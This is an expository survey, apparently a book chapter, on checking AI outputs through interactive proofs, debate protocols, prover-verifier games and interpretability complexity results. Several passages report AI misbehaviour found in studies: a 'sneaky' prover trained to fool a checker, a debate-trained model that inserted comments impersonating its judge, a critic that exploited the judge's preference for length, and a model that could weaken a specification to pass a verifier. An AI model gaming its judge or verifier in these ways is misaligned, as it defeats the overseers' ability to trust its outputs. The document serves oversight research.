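With x set to 10, the judge asks for the total as a function of y. The correct function is 10y + 1, but the prover sends 20y + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. The judge picks y = 3, which gives 61 instead of 31. The judge then asks for the function of z. The correct function is 30 − 29z, but the prover sends 30 + z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 61. The judge picks z = 5, which gives 35. The judge then computes g(10, 3, 5) directly and gets −115, which is 87 modulo 101. Since this is not 35, the judge rejects the claim.

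The prover's false claim goes undetected only if one of the judge's random numbers falls where the false line crosses the true one. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 3% in total. With sixty conditions, a polynomial of degree at most 10 in each, and a prime near 10¹⁸, the chance is below one in 10¹⁵. The judge needs sixty rounds instead of having to check 2⁶⁰ patients. To cover all of PSPACE, the proof also turns "for every" into multiplication and adds rounds that keep the degree low.

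An honest prover may need exponential time to do this. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum later found a version for computations with few successive layers of steps. Its prover needs only polynomial time, and its judge needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

However, the judge's last step evaluates the rule at x = 10, y = 3 and z = 5, which describes no real patient. The judge can still evaluate a formula there, but a pharmacist can't give an opinion on a patient who doesn't exist. The judge could calculate a value from the pharmacist's opinions on all eight real patients, but with sixty conditions that would take 2⁶⁰ opinions.

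### One changed answer

No cleverer proof can get around this for every computation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) model the oracle as a random function (the "random oracle model", or ROM). They proved that for any running time t, there is a computation that a judge can't check if the number of questions it asks the oracle grows more slowly than t, no matter how much the judge and the prover communicate.

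To see why, suppose a program asks a pharmacist 1,000 questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. The judge wants to ask only 100 of them. Now suppose the pharmacist's answer to one question, chosen at random, were reversed, so that the correct report changed. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program but feed it the original answer to that question, so that it sends the same messages as before. The judge can detect this only by asking that question, and so accepts a false report at least 90% of the time. Cheating needs hardly any more computation than honesty, so cryptography, which relies on limits to what a cheater can compute, doesn't help.

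### Outputs that survive some wrong answers

The example works only because changing a single one of the oracle's answers can reverse the output. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, which means that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 complaints and reports that most are justified, although people would find only 300 justified. To support its report, the model must give a list of verdicts that marks at least 501 complaints as justified, so at least 201 of the verdicts must be false. If the judge picks ten verdicts at random and asks people about those complaints, the chance of missing every false verdict is about 11%. With thirty verdicts, it is about 0.1%. These chances would be about the same for a million complaints with the same proportions.

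But the prover holds the list, and it is too long for the judge to read in full. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol begins with an interactive proof of proximity. The judge reads only a few entries, but can reject the list if it differs in many places from every list that gives the claimed output. Robustness ensures that the true list differs this much whenever the output is false. The prover then sends the entries the judge wants to see, and the judge puts each question to the oracle. Finally, the prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that the computation asks those questions. The polynomial method works here because the oracle plays no part in producing the questions.

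Proving the answers right is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose people first decide which complaints concern late deliveries, and their answers determine which complaints someone assesses for compensation. The prover must also show that the later questions fit the earlier answers. Another proof of proximity would show only that they fit some list of answers close to the true one. Many lists are that close, so the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the judge wants.

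The prover must therefore first send a checksum for each level of questions, which is a string that differs between any two lists of answers close to the true one. For seven yes-or-no answers, we can write the positions of the "yes" answers in binary and put a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s. If the "yes" answers are at positions 3 and 5, then 011 and 101 give 110. Changing the answer at position 2 would make the checksum 100, and changing the one at position 7 would make it 001. Each of the seven possible single changes gives a different checksum, so three bits are enough to distinguish the true list and the seven lists that differ from it in one answer. The prover can still send the checksum of a slightly wrong list, but it then has to stick to that list, and the output is still correct because of robustness. Chen and colleagues use longer checksums that can handle many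 changes at once. The judge works back from the last level to the first, with one proof of proximity per level.

A cryptographic version is simpler. The prover hashes the whole list into a short string, and can't alter an entry later unless it finds two inputs with the same hash. The prover proves that the hashed list leads to the claimed output, then reveals 2/ε random entries for the judge to check.

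| Kind of computation | Judge's questions to the oracle | Provers it guards against | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no follow-up questions | σ/ε | All | D |
| Robust, d levels of questions | σd/ε | All | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | Polynomial-time | Constant |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, with cryptography | 1 | Polynomial-time | log n |

The table leaves out constant factors and some logarithmic ones. D is the number of successive layers in the computation, n is the length of the input, and the chance of accepting a false output is at most 2^(−σ) in the top two rows. If σ = 20, that limit is about one in a million. With ε = 0.2, σ/ε is then 100, and with four levels of questions (d = 4), σd/ε is 400. The number of questions in the whole computation doesn't appear in this column, though without cryptography it affects the judge's running time.

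Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with their own leading example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If nine people check each of 1,000 passages, changing five of the 9,000 answers can reverse the verdict. The verdict is then robust to only four changes, so ε is 4/9,000 and 2/ε is 4,500 questions, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about every passage.

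The honest prover also has to match the oracle exactly on every entry the judge checks. A model that predicts people's answers with 95% accuracy would pass ten checks only 60% of the time, even if its final output were right. A judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then have to ask more questions.

### An oracle that is a polynomial

The last row of the table needs no robustness. The prover builds polynomials G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its claimed answer. It commits to both and proves that the computation gives the claimed output when it uses these questions and answers. The judge picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u), asks the oracle G(u), and checks that the oracle's answer equals F(u). If even one answer in F is false, F differs from the true polynomial and nearly always gives a different value at u. For a million questions and an oracle of degree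 100, the two polynomials agree on at most 10⁸ of the about 3 × 10³⁸ points available if the judge picks a 128-bit number.

A standard conversion turns any database into such an oracle. But the oracle's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so answering that one question can require reading all of them, and a pharmacist still can't answer it.

### Rewind the prover, or have people sign their answers

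Researchers have since found two other ways to keep a prover from changing its list. Guan and colleagues rely on the fact that people usually control the computer a model runs on. The judge can save the model's state, ask for one entry, restore the state and ask for another. Restoring the state removes any record of the first request, so the second answer can't depend on it. The guarantee requires robustness but no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography.

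A test of the protocol used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that identifies a digit from six visible pixels with 59.4% accuracy. The computation ran the classifier on up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) different sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. About 30% of the classifier's answers could change without affecting the result. The judge therefore needed only about 76 questions, for every computation size tested, to bring the chance of accepting a false result below 2⁻⁴⁰. Compared with running the largest computation directly, the judge took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long.

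The number of questions stayed nearly constant, as the theorem predicts, but the judge's running time grew faster than predicted, roughly with the square root of the computation's size. The experiment doesn't yet show that the protocol is useful. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images with robust results, and they note that a judge could estimate a majority vote from about as many samples without a prover. The prover becomes necessary when the computation uses the answers for more than a vote, such as to choose later questions, and the experiment didn't include this. The guarantee also fails if the model can save information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind, so internet access would be a problem.

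In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle sign its answers instead. If a physician digitally signs each judgement, the prover can't invent a judgement, and the judge doesn't need to ask the physician again. This works for every computation with an oracle, robust or not, provided the hash function is secure and the signer is honest and keeps the key secret. Signatures save the judge time, but somebody still has to give all the answers. For example, a lawyer would have to sign 1,000 judgements on a contract before the prover could begin.

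Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. For example, a drug company might want to prove that a molecule passes its tests without revealing the molecule. The researchers proved that neither one prover nor a debate can provide this privacy for every computation that uses an unsigned oracle, even if the judge has as much time as the computation takes. A judge who asks the laboratory about a molecule has to say which one, but doesn't have to ask if the answers are signed.

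### Training models to prove their answers

A protocol is of little use unless someone can train a model to play the prover. In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed judge. They trained models on transcripts of successful proofs, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs the judge accepted. One test problem was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, a model could answer 53 and give the equation 53 = 212 − 159 as part of its proof. The judge checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, which is 53, so none can be larger than 53.

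A false answer can't pass such a check, however the model produced it. Chen and colleagues note that the judge is sound against every prover, but the model's ability to prove true answers holds only on average over a distribution of inputs. So training can fail without doing harm, because the judge rejects a badly trained model's answers. The method works only for problems that already have an interactive proof, which rules out most questions of human judgement.

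Prover-verifier games train the judge as well. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the prover for getting the judge to accept a particular answer, whether or not it is true. They prove that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose two thirds of the prover's claims are true. If the prover commits first, it does best to send the same message every time, because the judge then learns nothing and is right most often by accepting everything. If the judge commits first to accepting only claims with a valid certificate, the prover does best to supply one whenever it exists. Equilibria like this second outcome also exist when both choose at the same time.

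Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model to predict whether a solution is correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the small model accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that it also accepts. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the small model became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The training needed known correct answers to tell the two provers apart.

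*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) presents further protocols with learned judges and tests them on checking code and on graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. A trained judge has no guarantee of soundness unless someone proves one. The UK AI Security Institute lists two open questions about such proofs, namely which problems allow them and how closely those problems resemble real uses. A judge trained to imitate a perfect judge can also fail. In an example from *Verify to Amplify* (2026), the learned judge's feedback changes what the reasoning model writes next, so the judge meets reasoning that wasn't in the transcripts it learned from. A judge that learns by interacting with the model succeeds on the same example.

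Formal verification avoids this problem by using a checker that doesn't need to be trained. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training models to write programs that satisfy an automatic verifier. A model could cheat by weakening the specification from "returns a safe dose" to "returns a number", so the training setup freezes the specification, and a separate audit of the submitted program can override the verifier's result. This works for any property that people can write down exactly, but they still have to decide what counts as a safe dose.

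### One prover or two

Chen and colleagues write that debate requires two systems of equal ability with proper incentives to oppose each other, and that one of them must tell the truth. When these conditions hold, an opponent can save the judge many questions. In the example with 1,000 answers and an even or odd total, an opponent who can predict the pharmacist's answers points to the false one, and the judge asks only one question. A lone prover can't convince the judge unless the judge asks nearly all 1,000.

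The two approaches overlap more when the opponent only samples, as in the sensitivity-based debate of Li and colleagues. They show that an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity ρ of at most about 1/ε, so their debate protocol can handle robust computations too. Debate can also handle some computations that aren't robust. Suppose a conclusion holds only if a model restated the question correctly and most of 999 studies support the answer. If the restatement is correct and 666 studies support the answer, changing the one answer about the restatement still reverses the conclusion, so the computation isn't robust to even one error in 1,000. But ρ is only about 5, because the opponent can check the restatement a fifth of the time and the studies the rest of the time.

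The single-prover protocols for robust computations also require people to write out the whole procedure in advance, including every query it might make. In debate, the system making a claim can decide how to break the claim down as the debate proceeds. Chen and colleagues leave open how a single prover could convince a judge who has no description of how to do the task.

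## Do the guarantees survive training and a judge who makes mistakes?

The theorems about debate prove that an honest player has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. During training, the debaters learn only from the judge's verdicts, and they don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an online learning problem, where questions arrive one at a time and a learner tries to keep its total number of mistakes low. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and argues for the answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a class of possible judges but not which of them they face. A wrong answer from the Proposer counts as a mistake whatever the verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the right answers, so they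 can keep making mistakes without finding out.

According to Lechner and colleagues, earlier papers by Xinyi Chen and others in 2024 and Gon Buzaglo and others in 2025 treated debate as a repeated game with a fixed table of payoffs. Both papers give efficient "no-regret" strategies, which do about as well on average as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. If both players use them, their average play approaches an equilibrium. But both papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, which a theory of learning would have to show.

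### Opponents who let errors pass

Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and the true answer is "yes". The Proposer can use argument A, which makes the judge say "yes" whatever the Responder does, or argument B, after which the judge agrees with the Responder. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and drops any combination that loses. If it starts with "no" and B, and the Responder doesn't object, it wins the round and keeps giving the same wrong answer in every later round. The Proposer starts with "no" and B a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

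A Responder that cares only about its worst-case number of losses has no reason to object, because against a perfect Proposer it loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses in rounds that the Responder could have won, which they call its regret. A Responder that minimises regret always objects, and the Proposer then finds "yes" and A after 1.5 failed attempts on average. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the Proposer's losses plus the Responder's regret, because the Responder could have won any round in which the Proposer was wrong. Each such round therefore either counts as a loss for the Proposer or adds to the Responder's regret.

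Debaters that minimise worst-case regret can still keep giving wrong answers. Suppose they face a stream of new questions whose true answer is always "no". For each question, only one of two arguments is safe from objections, and the Proposer has to guess which. It will lose half of these rounds to a good Responder, and no Proposer can do better. Suppose there is also one question on which the judge always gives the right verdict, whatever the debaters say. A Proposer that always answers this question at random loses half of those rounds too. Its worst-case regret is no higher than before, so it still counts as optimal, but if the extra question comes up in every round, the Proposer is wrong half the time forever. Two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake, because the first verdict gives them the answer.

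Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training debaters to cooperate. However, a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would also have optimal worst-case regret, and it would make only one mistake. The example therefore shows that worst-case regret is too weak a standard to guarantee learning, not that opponents can't learn. Cooperation also requires both debaters to want the right answer, and debate was meant to supervise systems that may not want it.

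### What a wrong verdict costs

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, using trees of possible debates. Each branching point in a tree is a question, and each branch is a possible answer with a full transcript, followed by a verdict and the next question. Every path must be consistent with at least one possible judge. A path's score is the largest number of its answers that could be wrong, given its verdicts. The debaters choose answers and transcripts that lead to the lowest score in the tree, and d is the highest such score across all trees. Lechner and colleagues prove that d is exactly the number of mistakes that the best deterministic debaters make in the worst case. If d is infinite, no deterministic debaters can guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

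One of their examples has a single question and, for d = 5, twenty possible arguments. Either the answer is "no" and the judge always says "no", or the answer is "yes" and the judge says "yes" only on hearing one particular argument. Each debate has room for two arguments, so the debaters can try all twenty in ten debates. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those ten debates, they make five mistakes, and none afterwards.

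Suppose the judge can give k = 100 wrong verdicts, and says "no" the first 100 times it hears the decisive argument. The debaters have to try each argument 101 times to be sure, which takes 1,010 debates. If they keep alternating, they can be wrong in 505 of them. Lechner and colleagues prove that any learner can be forced to make on the order of d·k mistakes, which here is 5 × 100 = 500, so cleverer guessing can reduce the number only by a constant factor.

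In ordinary online learning, the learner is given an answer to learn from after every guess. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes about k + √(kL) + L mistakes, where L, the Littlestone dimension, plays the role of d. With L = 5 and k = 100, and again ignoring constants, this is 100 + 22 + 5 = 127. Over time, the learner's error rate falls to the rate of wrong answers it receives, whereas a debate learner's error rate may stay above the judge's.

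Wrong verdicts can do damage even when no adversary chooses their timing. In another example, all questions have the same answer, and each allows four combinations of arguments. The judge reaches the right verdict on three of the four, but the debaters can't tell which is the exception. If they argue at random, 75% of the verdicts are right, and following the majority of past verdicts leads to fewer than nine mistakes on average. Suppose the judge is also wrong about a random third of the questions, whatever the debaters argue. The share of right verdicts is then 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information and the debaters are wrong half the time.

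Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to 16dk, or 8,000 here. The debaters run 4k = 400 copies of the learner that would be best with a perfect judge, and answer by majority vote. One copy, picked at random, chooses the arguments and is the only one to learn the verdict, so 100 wrong verdicts can mislead at most 100 copies. When the majority is wrong, at least 200 copies are wrong, and at least 100 of those have received only correct verdicts, so the chance of picking one of them is at least 1/4. Each copy can be picked while wrong only about five times before it has learned the answer, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 4 × 400 × 5 = 8,000.

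### Mistakes that everyone makes

The UK AI Security Institute notes that human judges' biases are highly correlated across time and between judges, so asking again or asking someone else often gets the same wrong answer. Suppose seven judges each answer about 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time, but if they all get the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges who make the same errors doesn't help.

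Most cases lie in between. If the errors of each pair of n judges have correlation r, the judges' average vote has the same variance as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which is never more than 1/r. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated r for juries made up of copies of one language model on the LLMBar benchmark. It was 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models. With r = 0.7, seven judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above about 1.4. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

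*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions on which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, but a developer who used the three models to check the judge would have caught almost none of its mistakes on these questions.

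Debate can make shared errors more harmful, because training debaters to win rewards them for finding those errors. A judge's 1% error rate gives little protection if a debater can steer most arguments to the questions the judge gets wrong. Repeating the debate doesn't help if people share the mistakes a false claim rests on. In the sensitivity-based protocol's example with three levels of studies, all 293 runs can then miss the false claim.

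Evidence can have the same problem. Suppose a conclusion rests on 66 favourable studies, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and fails if at least 17 are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is below one in 10¹⁸. If all 66 studies used the same data set and would be wrong together, the chance is 1%. In the worst case, errors occur only in groups of exactly 17, and the chance is 66/17 × 1%, or 3.9%. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate allows for this worst case, so it guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 3.9%.

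The institute warns that an AI system could supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source, which would make people overconfident. It lists two open problems: how to tell in practice whether evidence is independent, and whether a protocol can block questions that exploit systematic human error.

Debaters may plant other beliefs in the judge's mind even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements the debaters make or how they frame them. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater could win with evidence that also subtly blames poor maintenance. As a partial remedy, they propose a sliding-window consistency check, which lets the opponent challenge a series of recent statements that all lean the same way. The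 check adds to the judge's work and catches only a persistent slant.

### Experiments in which the judge lacks information

The first successful experiments gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% with no help, and model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time.

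These results support the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a quotation can settle the dispute. The complexity theorems are instead about a judge who can see the whole problem but can't work out the answer. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested this case in 2024 with questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these questions, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

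Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who makes mistakes. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

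This tests the assumption that the opponent can find errors the judge would miss. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They later added a mathematics task, and in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) they conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in their first experiments, so those experiments do not support the theorems' result that longer debates can settle harder questions.

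*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded most often of the four oversight games tested at a given gap, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. The original debate theorem doesn't predict this decline, because its judge can rely on an honest player who is as strong as the dishonest one and never makes a mistake.

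### Experiments that train the debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training models to win debates made judges 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. When the only reward came from persuading the judge, the model learned to cheat. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic earned whatever share of the judge's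 votes the solver lost, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Debate is meant to work without the true answers, and training on them reached 77.3%.

The critic objected too often, rather than letting errors pass like the opponent in Lechner and colleagues' first example. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

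They also tested whether a truthful critic can learn to win. They used the true answers to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, so it could recognise the truth but had difficulty getting the judge to accept it. The completeness half of the debate theorems assumes that this difficulty does not arise.

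Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, to match the theorem's leader-follower structure. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium and what gradient-based training can find, not just to the models' small size. But the models had only about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations, so larger ones might do better.

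### Experiments on the judges

The theorems also assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who start out with false beliefs. They collected 507 judgements from people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true and a false statement. The model judges below had no beliefs assigned to them:

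| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Most of the model judges probably knew the facts already, so debate could not improve their accuracy much.

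Carro and colleagues also combined several people's judgements. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate as a group brought no further improvement. Expanding a panel of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

When the judges on a seven-member panel were all copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion moved the minority towards the truth. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas.

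## How hard is it to explain what a network computes?

Debate and interactive proofs check a system's answers without looking inside it. Interpretability researchers study the network itself and try to identify which facts about the input, or which parts of the network, produced an answer. Whether they can do this efficiently depends on what counts as an explanation, so theorists first replace "explain this decision" with exact questions.

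Suppose a program flags patients for a pharmacist to review. It gives 4 points for kidney disease, 3 for being over 75, 2 for taking a blood thinner and 1 for smoking, and flags anyone with at least 5. An 80-year-old with kidney disease who neither smokes nor takes a blood thinner has 7 points, so the program flags them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies three questions about such decisions.

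The minimum change required is the smallest number of facts that would have to differ for the decision to flip. Here it is one, because without kidney disease the patient has only 3 points. A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. Kidney disease alone isn't enough, because it gives only 4 points, but kidney disease and age together are enough. Counting completions means fixing some facts and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a flag. If we fix only kidney disease, 7 of the 8 possible patients get a flag. The exception is a younger non-smoker who takes no blood thinner.

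A program like this, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold, is a perceptron. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that never asks the same question twice on one path, and a decision tree is a simple case of it. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network made of layers of neurons. Each neuron (a "ReLU") adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each question is for each type of model:

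| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some k facts settle the output? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The "complete" problems are the hardest in their class. In coNP, "no" answers have short certificates. For example, a single patient who shares the listed facts but gets a different decision proves that those facts don't determine the decision. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form ∃x ∀y, such as whether there is a set of facts that fixes the output no matter how the rest are filled in. #P contains the problems of counting how many certificates an NP problem has.

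Networks are hard to explain because they can compute any logical formula. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it is a NOT gate. One that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. A general method for explaining networks would therefore have to solve any puzzle expressible as a logical formula.

### Which models are more interpretable?

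People often say that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, and the table mostly supports this. Every question is easier for decision diagrams than for networks, and every question except counting is easier for perceptrons than for networks. But neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier than the other for every question. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, while for a perceptron it only requires ranking the facts by how many points each adds. Counting, however, is easy for the tree and hard for the perceptron.

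Counting is hard for perceptrons only when the weights have many digits, and even then an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any accuracy we choose. For networks, under standard assumptions, counting is hard even when the weights have few digits, and no efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any accuracy we choose. Barceló and colleagues also found that the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse.

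These results measure computing time, not human understanding. An algorithm can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, but that reason might list 3,000 input values. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have the right definition of interpretability, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions chosen.

Their questions are local, since each concerns one decision. A global question covers every input, and its answer can be quite different. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each. It asks how many blocks the classifier needs to keep all its decisions the same. Eleven blocks were enough for 510 held-out images, but the classifier needed 15 for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Checking that a model can ignore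 even one input variable without changing any decision is coNP-complete in general. Simas could answer the question for this classifier because it was a decision tree, so comparing its leaves with one another covered every input.

### Searching for circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. Much of this work involves searching for circuits, which are parts of a network that account for one of its behaviours. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still gives the whole network's output when all the other neurons are switched off. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this and other kinds of circuit in multilayer perceptrons.

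Most of the searches are intractable. Finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every input. It is also NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that changes the output when its activity is replaced with values from another input. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-hard, so we can't easily tell whether they are common enough for a search to find one by chance.

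Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps to find a circuit of k = 20 neurons among n = 10,000 would need about 10 billion steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Trying every set of 20 neurons would mean checking about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm of the faster kind exists for finding sufficient circuits. This holds even if the circuit's size, the network's depth, its largest weight and its numbers of inputs and outputs are all small, as they can be in a very wide network.

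Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't make the problem much easier either. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage we choose. Randomised algorithms that are right with high probability, and algorithms that are right on all but a few networks, also fail.

One weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Such a circuit works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. A binary search can find one by listing the neurons in any order and switching off the first half, then switching off more if the circuit still works and fewer if it doesn't. The circuit works with nothing switched off and fails with everything switched off, so halving the range each time leads to a neuron whose removal breaks the remaining circuit. For a million neurons this takes 20 tests. However, the rest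 of the circuit may be almost entirely superfluous.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of circuit discovery. A popular method, which Arthur Conmy and others published in 2023, tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. Since it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. These can look convincing on the inputs used in the search and then fail on others.

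### Certifying a circuit over a whole region

Ruling out such failures requires checking infinitely many inputs at once. Neural network verification does this by determining whether any input in a given region makes the network produce an output from a given unsafe set. For example, it can determine whether any patient aged 60 to 70 who weighs 50 to 60 kilograms could get a dose above the limit.

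Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that this is NP-hard for ReLU networks. If we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a solver can check it quickly. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns.

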